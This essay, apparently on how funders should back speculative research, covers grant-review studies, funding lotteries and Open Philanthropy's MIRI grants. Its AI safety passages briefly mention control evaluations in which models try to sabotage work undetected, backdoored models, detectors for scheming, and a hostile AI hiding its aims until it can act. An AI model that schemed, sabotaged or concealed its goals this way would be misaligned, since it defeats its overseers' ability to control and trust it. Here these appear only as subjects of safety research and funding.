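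Later models restored part of the original conclusion. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, thought some of the first model's assumptions were implausible, and found that under different assumptions a mixture of explorers and followers helps, with one restriction. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that a mixture helps only when problems are hard enough. That fits the results for Zollman's doctors, and hard problems are common in AI safety. But a funder can't use any of these models to work out what share of a real budget should go to mavericks.

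### Incentives against unusual ideas

Even if a field would benefit from mavericks, its institutions may not employ them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, and he believes that changes in how science works have made this problem worse.

In the early nineteenth century, many scientists had private incomes and could follow strange ideas without asking anyone. As science became a profession, scientists' careers came to depend on the approval of colleagues. After the Second World War, governments began funding much more research through grants for specific projects, which other experts review in advance. An applicant who wants to question the foundations of a subject has to persuade people who built their careers on them. Very large projects add to the pressure to conform, because hundreds of people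 have to agree on a plan before the work starts.

Stanford's argument shows why researchers might avoid radical ideas, but not how many good ideas science has lost as a result. Reviewers also reject many bad ideas. *The genius of the amateur*, in Works in Progress, describes another loss, the long-term industrial laboratories where companies used to support exploratory work.

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives suit what its researchers know and need to find out. He thinks contemporary science does too little to reward creativity. The study of threats to human survival needs creativity, he argues, because it deals with unprecedented events and great uncertainty. In a later book chapter, he contrasts a creative approach with a conservative one that rewards competition and productivity, and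 calls for research that is multidisciplinary, pluralistic and opportunistic.

His idea favours speculation only for some kinds of work. A team measuring how often a monitor misses harmful outputs has a clear question and should follow strict, conventional methods, while a team looking for dangers that nobody has listed needs more freedom. A funder who judges both teams by how much they publish will probably discourage the second. Excusing both from testing would lead to poor measurements from the first.

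### Neural networks and string theory

The history of neural networks, the method behind today's leading AI systems, is a good argument for patience. Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons can't compute some basic functions, and interest fell. It revived in the 1980s when researchers showed how to train networks with several layers, then fell again in the 1990s as many researchers turned to methods with a firmer mathematical basis.

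A few funders still supported work on neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme, led by Geoffrey Hinton, that brought together researchers who still believed in the approach. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best team.

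The sceptics' doubts had been reasonable, because the 2012 network needed more than a million labelled photographs and fast processors designed for video games, and earlier researchers had neither. Funders can't simply copy this example, since for every neglected method that succeeded there may be many that deserved their neglect. But the research was fairly cheap to keep going, and it had already produced some useful results, including systems that read handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

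String theory shows what can happen when a speculative programme becomes popular. It proposes that the basic constituents of nature are tiny vibrating strings, and it might unite gravity with the rest of physics. It too was neglected in the 1970s, but John Schwarz kept working on it at the California Institute of Technology, where the physicist Murray Gell-Mann protected his position. In 1984 Schwarz and Michael Green removed an apparent inconsistency in the theory, and physicists rushed to join them.

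In 2006 the physicist Lee Smolin complained that string theorists held so many of the posts in fundamental physics that young people with other ideas struggled to find jobs. No experiment had confirmed a distinctive prediction of the theory, and most of the energies involved were far beyond any accelerator. Its defenders replied that physicists had chosen it because the alternatives were weaker. They could also point to new mathematics and a better understanding of black holes. Nobody can check what the people who failed to find jobs would have discovered, so it is hard to prove or refute the claim that string theory crowded out other discoveries.

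A dominant programme can crowd out alternatives even when experiments are possible. Works in Progress reports that Alzheimer's research concentrated for decades on the theory that a protein called amyloid beta causes the disease. The theory still has some value, but its near-monopoly on money and attention pushed aside other promising ideas, such as inflammation.

String theory was as speculative in 1975 as in 2005, but by 2005 it had far more of the jobs. For Kitcher, a field loses little and may gain a lot when one person moves from a crowded programme to an empty one, whichever is more speculative. The neural network researchers also had public contests in which they could beat their rivals. Without such a test, a programme can keep growing because its members hire and review one another.

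### What openness requires besides tolerance

The ulcer researchers did tolerate dissent. Before Palmer's study, Freedberg and Barron had published evidence of spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the staining method Palmer later used was unsuitable. Palmer cited their paper and used the method anyway. Freedberg and Barron's study was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up.

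A modest grant to repeat the study with a better stain might have helped more than politeness. Openness therefore requires money for follow-up work on unpopular results, and it requires the majority to answer specific criticisms of its methods. In AI safety, a funder could pay a second team to test the scheming detector on the kinds of deception its critics think it will miss.

Unusual programmes also need enough time and people to get a fair trial. If a one-year grant to a single researcher produces little, the reason may be the size of the grant rather than the quality of the idea. In return, the funder can ask the team to say beforehand what would count as progress, and have someone outside the programme keep the record that Lakatos wanted scientists to admit. If the programme grows, the funder should also check whether it has left room for its rivals.

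Researchers will find it hard to admit failure if doing so ends their careers. A funder could promise another year's salary to any team that closes its own programme and publishes what went wrong. That would cost much less than funding the programme for five more years after its members have stopped believing in it.

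## What studies of science funding have measured

Kyle Stanford's complaint about grant review includes two empirical claims, that reviewers discourage radical ideas and that science suffers for it. Economists and sociologists have studied both, mostly in medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps detailed records of its grants and librarians index papers by subject. They have fairly good evidence that reviewers mark down very unusual proposals, but much weaker evidence of how much a field loses as a result.

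### How reviewers score unusual proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) came closest to a proper experiment. The researchers redesigned part of an American medical school's grant competition for research on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 members of the school's faculty and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 short proposals submitted. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's names.

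The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers. A librarian assigned the keywords from a standard medical list. On a scale of 1 to 10, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for the topic, the applicant's record and the proposal's length and layout. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, a small increase in novelty raised the score.

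Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own, with the closest reviewers giving scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, and they think the scores were lower because experts notice more faults.

Random assignment makes the result about expertise fairly secure, but nobody can assign novelty at random. The novelty estimate also rests on 689 scores, all for proposals from the host university, which submitted only 72. The researchers never saw how the projects turned out, so they couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average and deserved their low scores.

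The way funders combine reviewers' scores can add to the penalty on novel ideas. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that agencies usually take a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer. Suppose five reviewers each give a familiar proposal 7, and give an unusual one 10, 10, 9, 3 and 2. The familiar proposal wins by 7 to 6.8, although three of the five reviewers thought the unusual one was much better. A funder looking for a few large successes might well prefer the unusual one.

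### Slow recognition

Novel research that reviewers approve can still look unsuccessful for years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (*Bias against novelty in science*, 2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all the sciences. They classed an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals from distant fields. Only about 11 percent of the articles contained a new combination.

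Wang and colleagues found that citation counts varied more among the most novel articles than among the rest. The most novel articles were more likely to end up among the most cited, but less likely to be top-cited in the short term, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A funder who counts citations after three years could therefore cancel some of its best projects.

The measure of novelty is crude, since a paper can cite an unusual combination of journals without having a new idea, or present a new idea while citing the usual ones. The researchers studied published articles, not funding decisions, so their results show how relying on early citations could mislead a funder but not how often this happens.

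### Evidence that reviewers can pick winners

In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) matched the review scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants, awarded between 1980 and 2008, with the papers and patents they produced. Among these funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 19 percent fewer high-impact papers. The drop in high-impact papers means reviewers weren't just picking safe projects that would produce many ordinary papers.

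The scores still predicted results when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publications, past grants, institutions and career stages. This suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposals themselves and did not just favour famous applicants.

The study's main weakness is that it can't count the loss when reviewers rejected a brilliant idea, because nobody can trace the results of a grant that NIH didn't award. It also relies on citations, which may hide some bias against novelty among the more recent grants, because their most original papers had less time to gain recognition.

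Scores are also much less informative about one grant than about thousands. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren took the results as a sign that reviewers "do on average have a clue". Another commentator, Berg, noted that some grants with excellent scores produced little and some that barely got funded did extremely well.

Lab Manager's *Researchers Peer Review System for Awarding NIH Grants Is Flawed* describes a reanalysis of 102,740 of the same grants, done when NIH funded only about the top 10 percent of proposals. The researchers found that among proposals in the best fifth, scores did little to separate the more productive from the less productive. Both results can be true, because reviewers may be good at telling strong proposals from weak ones but poor at ranking the strong ones, which is what a funder with little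 money needs them to do.

### Longer grants and tolerance for failure

A funder can also encourage risky work by changing what happens after the award. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. NIH usually funds a specific project for three to five years and expects results before it renews the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, funds individual scientists and lets them change direction. At the time of the study, it funded them for five years, treated the first review leniently and phased the money out if it didn't renew.

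The economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. After weighting the two groups to make their earlier records similar, they estimated that the institute's support raised output by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number of papers in the most-cited 1 percent. The institute's scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that did worse than any of their own work from before the appointment. Both increases would be expected if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

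But the institute selects people it expects to do exceptionally well, and its judges may have seen promise that didn't yet show in publications. Its scientists also gained money and prestige, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the institute's patience. The blogger who writes Nintil thinks the effect may be too large to be true, and doubts that the approach would work for scientists outside a narrow elite. Azoulay has also said it is unclear how well the model can scale.

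### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The people who dominate a field may discourage new ideas even if its funders don't. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim by comparing the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading figure was still alive.

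After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 percent more. The increase was largest for papers that others later cited heavily:

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in outsiders' papers after the death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
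| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on research from outside it. The economists found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leader. But fewer of them entered where the leader's former collaborators held positions that controlled funding or publication.

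These results don't show that the subfields were better off overall. The total number of papers rose by about 5 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The table also leaves out the collaborators, who may have produced fewer important papers after losing their colleague. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to sciences that organise their work differently.

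### Do large fields stop changing?

Growth could also entrench old ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They suspected that readers facing too many new papers fall back on famous ones, and that many new ideas appearing at once keep any one of them from getting wide attention.

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year. When a subject publishes 1,000 papers a year, the correlation between one year's ranking and the next is about 0.25, where 1 would mean an identical order. At 100,000 papers a year, it is about 0.74. The few new papers that become part of the most-cited 0.1 percent in a small field typically take about nine years to get there. In the largest fields they take less than one, which suggests that papers there rarely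 gain a following gradually.

Older fields tend to be larger, so age may explain some of this. A mature field may also keep citing the same papers because they are right. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself over time, controlling for the year. A tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add 0.18, well under half of the original gap of 0.49. Size still seems to matter, but less than the simple comparison suggests.

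A better-known claim is that science as a whole has become less disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, examined about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure depends on whether later researchers who cite a paper also cite the work it was based on:

disruption = (f − b) ÷ (f + b + r)

Here f is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its references, b is the number that cite both, and r is the number that cite only its references. A paper that makes earlier work irrelevant scores close to 1, and one that reinforces earlier work scores close to −1. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field.

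Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, attribute the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and r must both be zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such entries are more common among older papers, and most of the original documents did have references. Suppose 10 percent of papers in an early year lack references in the database, compared with 1 percent in a late year, and all other papers score zero. The average score would fall 90 percent, from 0.10 to 0.01, without any change in the research. Holst and colleagues also showed that random citations could reproduce the decline if the faulty entries were kept.

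In 2025 Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a statistically significant decline remains after removing papers without references, even in their critics' analysis. They also argued that the critics' database had more faulty entries than theirs. The dispute is now largely about the size of the decline, and the headline figure of more than 90 percent is too doubtful for a funder to rely on. In the original paper, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. The average could therefore have fallen because scientists published many more ordinary papers, which would matter little to someone looking for rare successes. The original study also compared periods rather than funding systems, so it couldn't show that grant review caused the decline.

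Chu and Evans used the same measure for part of their argument. They reported that 49 percent of papers were more disruptive than not in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13 percent in fields publishing 100,000. The same fault could exaggerate that gap if papers from small fields more often lacked recorded references in their data. Their results on the ranking of the most-cited papers don't depend on this measure.

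### Choosing grants by lottery

A funder could stop asking reviewers to rank good proposals if they can't do it reliably. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) estimated how much luck already affects which proposals are funded. The study took reviewers' scores for 2,705 applications to Australia's main medical research funder and repeatedly resampled them to imitate small changes in the panel's membership. The same 255 applications won in every trial, and the same 1,662 lost. The other 788, or 29 percent, won in some trials and lost in others. This method shows that the scores were unstable, but it can't show which of those 788 applications deserved the money.

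The philosopher Shahar Avin argues that funders should openly use a lottery in cases like these. Reviewers would fund the few outstanding proposals, reject the poor ones, and draw lots among the rest. In a computer model based on Weisberg and Muldoon's grid, he found that lotteries did better than peer review when there were many approaches to explore. He also thinks they would reduce bias and save time. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013) estimated that Australian researchers spent 550 working years preparing 3,727 proposals for a single funding round, about four in five of which were rejected.

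Li and Agha's results suggest that reviewers' scores contain some information, which a lottery ignores, but the loss may be small among proposals of similar quality. Suppose a funder has 40 good proposals and money for 20. If the 20 that reviewers prefer each have a 10 percent chance of a major success and the others each have a 9 percent chance, funding the preferred 20 gives an expected 2.0 successes and a lottery among all 40 gives 1.9. If the chances were 15 and 4 percent, funding the preferred 20 would give 3.0 and the lottery would still give 1.9.

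Several funders have tried allocating grants by lottery. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants among proposals that reviewers judge to be workable and able to transform their field. Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants and found that 63 percent accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40 percent accepted one for other kinds of grants. Applicants who had won were more favourable than those who had lost. People who chose to apply for a lottery are also probably more favourable than scientists in general.

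In 2022, the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a three-year trial of awarding grants of up to £10,000 by lottery among proposals that reviewers judged good enough. The Academy reported that awards were going to more universities and to more scholars from ethnic minorities than in earlier years, though changes in who applied may explain part of the increase.

Results like these show who applies and who wins, which a funder can learn within months, but not whether the research is better. A project funded in 2022 may not produce its main paper until 2024 or 2025, and if it is highly novel, Wang and colleagues would expect its citations to come late. A lottery's winners and losers have passed the same filter and differ only by chance, so comparing them years later shows what the grants achieved. The study of the Howard Hughes institute had no such comparison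 and had to rely on statistical adjustments.

Reviewers who mark down very novel proposals could still filter them out before the draw. A lottery among the remaining conventional projects would save time but wouldn't make the research more novel.

### A small field with a deadline

Reviewers in AI safety probably also penalize novel proposals, because the bias seems to come from how people judge unfamiliar ideas rather than from anything specific to medicine. It could be worse in a small field, where the same few experts review most proposals and know the subject well enough to find faults in all of them. A funder can look at the spread of scores as well as the average, or let each reviewer approve one proposal a year that the others dislike. Neither change would do much harm if the bias turns out to be small.

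Reviewers' ability to predict results probably carries over less well to AI safety. NIH reviewers judge subjects in which thousands of earlier projects have succeeded or failed, and applicants usually supply preliminary data. AI safety reviewers have a much shorter record to learn from. They can still tell whether the team with the scheming detector understands statistics and has built working software. The Australian and NIH results give them little reason to spend weeks deciding which of ten competent teams is best.

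A short deadline makes it hard to copy the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. DeepMind's safety researchers consider it plausible that AGI will be developed by 2030, and a five-year grant awarded in late 2026 would end after that. A funder could keep some of the institute's tolerance for early failure by promising not to judge a team on its first year's results, and by paying salaries for a few months after a project closes. Nobody has measured whether such a short version would work. The deadline also makes research less valuable if others are slow to recognise it, unless the funder takes the results directly to the people who could use them.

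Life scientists work in many small, partly separate subfields, and Azoulay and his co-authors caution that other sciences may not behave the same way. But a funder who suspects that outsiders are staying away could reserve some grants for people who have never worked with the leading AI safety groups, without waiting for anyone to retire. Someone outside those groups could review the grants. Some newcomers will repeat old mistakes, so they may need an experienced adviser.

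Whether Chu and Evans's warning applies to AI safety depends on how broadly the field is defined. AI safety is small by itself, but it is part of artificial intelligence, one of the ten largest subjects in their data. If a safety paper competes for attention with all other AI research, it may go unread even though few people work on its topic.

A small field could easily copy funding lotteries but would have trouble testing them. Suppose 5 percent of the grants that a panel chooses lead to a major result, and a funder hopes that a lottery would raise this to 10 percent. The funder would need about 435 grants under each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and a small field would take many years to make that many. A single draw could also eliminate the only team working under a particular assumption, which would defeat Krakovna's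 aim of covering many assumptions. The funder can avoid this by grouping proposals by assumption and holding a separate draw in each group.

The measure of success is the hardest part of these studies to apply to AI safety. Almost all of them count papers, citations or patents, which don't measure whether a research project made AI safer. For the scheming detector, a funder can use a more direct measure, such as how often it misses deceptive models that another team has built. Strategic work has no such test, and its best results may be advice that changes a decision without anyone citing it. None of the studies covered research of that kind, so they give almost no guidance on how to fund it.

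## How funders have judged speculative AI safety research

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has left a detailed record of how it judged a speculative AI safety programme. Between 2016 and 2019 it made three grants to MIRI while doubting MIRI's main line of research. The staff member who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety work also published his reasoning, with probabilities.

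### What MIRI wanted to understand

MIRI's programme, highly reliable agent design, aimed to describe in full how an ideal AI system should reason and decide, leaving aside how much computing power it would need. Its main questions included:

- how a system should learn about a world that contains the system itself;
- how it should decide when other agents can predict its choices or are copies of it;
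- how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has no time to work out;
- how it can trust a more powerful successor that it can't simulate.

The closest existing work was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer could run exactly.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had been early to explain the problem of giving AI the right values and partly because its research might improve.

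### Dewey's 20 percent and 10 percent

The member of staff was Daniel Dewey. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the programme, and ended up with a simple one. Advanced AI will have huge effects, and after some point people may be unable to correct it. Developers who don't understand how such a system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it, and even a minor one could be catastrophic, so they should work out the theory before they build the system. Dewey compared this to basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

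Dewey accepted much of this argument in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He agreed that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, and that any advanced system was worrying if nobody could explain why it would be safe. But he doubted that MIRI's programme would supply the explanation. He gave the programme about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI in time, assuming that it reached maturity and that other researchers did relatively little work on alignment in the meantime.

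Dewey's main doubt was whether MIRI's theory would apply to real systems. He could find no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, but MIRI claimed its theory would do much more than inspire people. The theory might take too much computation to use, and approximations to it might lose the properties that made it attractive. It might also use the wrong concepts. For instance, someone could describe a neural network as a rough version of an ideal reasoner and still learn nothing about how the network fails. Dewey thought these problems were more likely if advanced AI came soon, because it would then probably resemble the machine learning of 2017.

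Dewey also saw the programme's lack of support among AI researchers as evidence against it. He took seriously the possibility that MIRI's position outside universities and its unusual way of writing had put them off, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance in philosophy. But the reviewers had mostly described MIRI's papers accurately, and in several cases some of them found the work novel and impressive, so he didn't think they had simply misunderstood. Researchers had also adopted other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to make AI systems accept correction. A commenter replied that most of the field had never heard of the problems in the programme, so its lack of interest was weak evidence.

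Dewey's estimate fell to about 10 percent once he allowed for other research. He was most hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea largely from Paul Christiano. A system that reaches its decisions only through steps people endorse is unlikely to decide on something terrible. It doesn't need a perfect understanding of people, as long as it knows that they would object to being killed and asks them when it is unsure. If developers turned out to need MIRI's kind of theory, Dewey expected that some weaker systems would fail first in ways that revealed the need. He admitted that other failures would give no warning, because a system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

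Dewey thought there was a roughly 75 percent chance that other research was more promising. If that meant a 75 percent chance that MIRI's work would be unnecessary, and the two estimates were independent, his 20 percent would fall to 5. He settled on 10 without giving a calculation, but he wrote that the confidence of MIRI's researchers, whom he respected, significantly raised the lowest figure he was willing to give. He thought it would be a mistake to give them only a 1 percent chance of being closer to the truth than he was.

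### From a probability to a budget

Dewey then had to decide how much money a 10 percent chance justified. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks. MIRI's programme was worse at this than other safety research because it attracted so few AI researchers. But other funders were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could easily use more money.

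He concluded that the programme should have enough support for people to find out whether it was more important than it looked. MIRI was already about the right size for that, so he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

Dewey's 10 percent figure was the chance that a mature programme would help. He did not estimate how much funding one more salary would improve the programme's chance of reaching maturity, which a funder also needs to know. His figure therefore does not, on its own, support one reader's view that a 10 percent chance of being essential to human survival would justify employing everyone available.

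He said his estimate would be most likely to rise if someone used this kind of theory to diagnose or fix a problem in an existing AI system. He suggested looking at AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It has to estimate the outcome of calculations too long to finish, which is one of the problems MIRI was studying. Peirce would have liked this test because it costs far less than the programme itself.

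### MIRI's reply

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, called Dewey's account a decent summary but corrected parts of it. He didn't expect trivial bugs to cause a catastrophe, because even a seriously flawed design would most likely either fail to work or be so obviously misaligned that its developers wouldn't deploy it. He was more worried about early choices that seem small and are hard to reverse. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and programs still have security holes because of it.

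Soares also denied that each of MIRI's topics matched a particular disaster. MIRI studied uncertainty about mathematics because any system that reasons realistically about the world has to deal with it. He thought that understanding how a system reasons should help with many dangers at once, including systems that deceive their programmers, and that developers would find it very hard to add this understanding late in a project. AIXI's lack of influence didn't trouble him, because AIXI mostly combined existing ideas. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes.

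Three years later, people were still unsure exactly what they disagreed about. *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a post from June 2020, separated three arguments that MIRI might be making:

| What the theory would do | Critics' main objection |
|---|---|
| Make researchers less confused about reasoning, even if the theory stays imprecise | An imprecise theory can't help to align real systems |
| Be precise enough for someone to design a safe agent from scratch | Nobody can find such a theory, or it wouldn't help with real systems |
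| Predict what any agent will do, including one built by machine learning | Nobody can find such a theory |

The post mostly doubted that MIRI was making the last of these arguments. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's safety plans, rejected the one in the top row. He thought an imprecise theory could guide work built directly on it, but not work further removed, and that MIRI's theory could improve AGI only by improving machine learning first.

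This confusion made the programme hard to assess. If MIRI failed to find a precise theory, that would be strong evidence against the argument in the middle row but would hardly affect the argument in the row above.

### Was the rival idea better, or only newer?

Wei Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had been discussed at least ten times as much online. He considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising, but thought it was too early to value MIRI's work less because of it.

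Christiano agreed in part, but answered that his own proposal was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that many of its problems would also come up for MIRI. Dewey found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid, even though Christiano was the only person making them. Dai suspected that they seemed simple because critics hadn't yet forced Christiano to complicate them. For example, if a human overseer forbids an AI system to use a dangerous technique, Christiano would have to explain how the system could compete with others that use it.

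Karnofsky's argument for shrinking rough estimates implies that a funder should discount a proposal more heavily when few people have examined it. Dewey partly allowed for this by citing the small amount of work on the approach as one reason he was not more confident in it.

A commenter in the same discussion found that all four technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's 2016 MIRI grant came from machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and that two of them worked at OpenAI. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, it didn't seem to have consulted comparable advisers who were likely to be critical. Another participant defended the OpenAI grant but agreed that the public explanation of it reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy.

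Tobias Baumann thought the answer depended on how suddenly AI improves. If developers get only one attempt, they need a complete theory more, whereas gradual progress would let them test systems and correct mistakes. One reader objected that even if progress was gradual, a hostile system could hide its aims for years. Another replied that a hostile system with many rivals might find waiting too risky, so some would probably act too early and reveal the danger.

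### The grant of October 2017

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sooner than it had planned, with $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) gives two main reasons. First, an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Second, Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

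Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research, concluding only that it had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other safety work. This reasoning combines Krakovna's argument for covering neglected assumptions with Karnofsky's for accepting a high risk of failure.

The grant to MIRI came to $1.25 million a year, and the funder aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Three months earlier, Open Philanthropy (2017) had announced $2.4 million over four years, or $600,000 a year, for safety research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, which it considered one of the world's leading deep learning laboratories. MIRI received about twice as much per year despite the funder's doubts, but its grant helped support a whole organisation rather than particular research.

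One review was reasonable evidence about the quality of MIRI's mathematics, which Open Philanthropy had struggled to judge. It was much weaker evidence that the mathematics would apply to real AI systems, which was Dewey's main doubt. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it wouldn't normally give a laboratory so much because of one such review, and said it had also considered MIRI's thoughtfulness, values and history. In February 2019 it added $2.65 million over two years, and wrote that it saw the basic arguments for and against much as before.

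### What became of the programme

By 2017 MIRI was already moving its main effort to new alignment projects that involved much more engineering. In 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". By 2023 MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it made policy and communications its priorities in the hope of an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. The following year it closed its agent foundations team, which had continued the older theoretical work. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and hadn't yet secured money to continue.

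These events don't show whether Dewey's 10 percent was right, because he was estimating how much a mature programme would help and the programme never reached maturity. Deep learning has so far produced the leading systems, and Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the work would be least useful if AI developed this way. MIRI closed the team, but not because anyone had shown that the theory was useless. Dewey had suggested trying the theory on an existing system, but a grant for general support didn't require that. The grant left MIRI free to change its plans, so the funder learned less about the programme it had doubted.

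Some people still think the field gave up too early. Richard Ngo, in his history of alignment, *What just happened* (2026), calls agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently aims for deep scientific progress. One reader doubted that intelligence is simple enough for a theory like those in physics. A defender answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin.

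Another early contributor, whose work produced the main result of one of the field's papers, loved the subject as mathematics and philosophy but saw little connection to the AI systems companies are now building. This testimony is fairly strong because the contributor had good reason to claim a closer connection.

### Grading topics in advance

For a later round of technical grants, Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas. It starred its favourites and marked others with a dagger to show that it would hold proposals in those areas to a high bar. It encouraged applicants choosing between areas to avoid the daggered ones. Applicants therefore knew before applying that the standard of proof depended partly on their topic.

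One favourite was control evaluations, in which one team designs a way to get useful work out of AI models and an opposing team makes the models try to sabotage the work without getting caught. The experiment tests what would happen if future models schemed. This is a good way to fund work on an uncertain danger, because applicants have to put their method through a demanding test but don't have to prove that the danger will arise.

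The team with the scheming detector could apply under another of the funder's favoured topics, research on models deliberately trained to misbehave when they receive certain inputs. The funder was most interested in defences that recognise those inputs while the model is running. It required the attackers to have full control of the model's internal settings, and studies that restricted them risked rejection, so the detector's designers couldn't make the test easy for themselves.

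Open Philanthropy also invited studies that might make the danger look smaller. For example, researchers could test whether apparently deceptive models were just playing a role, or try to replicate a surprising result about safety training. Summerfield and colleagues asked for this kind of care when they criticized research on scheming.

Highly reliable agent design would have fitted these areas badly because it offered no model for an opposing team to attack. The same would be true of research on any danger that researchers can't yet reproduce in a model.

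The UK's AI Security Institute was more open to theory in its Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million and partners that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's AI safety institute. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million. The institute wanted ideas from complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science as well as experiments on current models, so a mathematician with no machine learning experiments to show would have had a better chance there.

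### Much less detail on strategic work

Open Philanthropy also funded strategic research, though on a smaller scale among the grants that Dewey handled. He investigated a two-year grant of $100,000 to AI Impacts, which was described by Open Philanthropy as support for work on strategic questions about advanced AI. At $50,000 a year, the grant was a twenty-fifth of the yearly amount MIRI received from its 2017 grant. The two organisations could use very different amounts of money, so the gap doesn't show how much Open Philanthropy valued strategic work.

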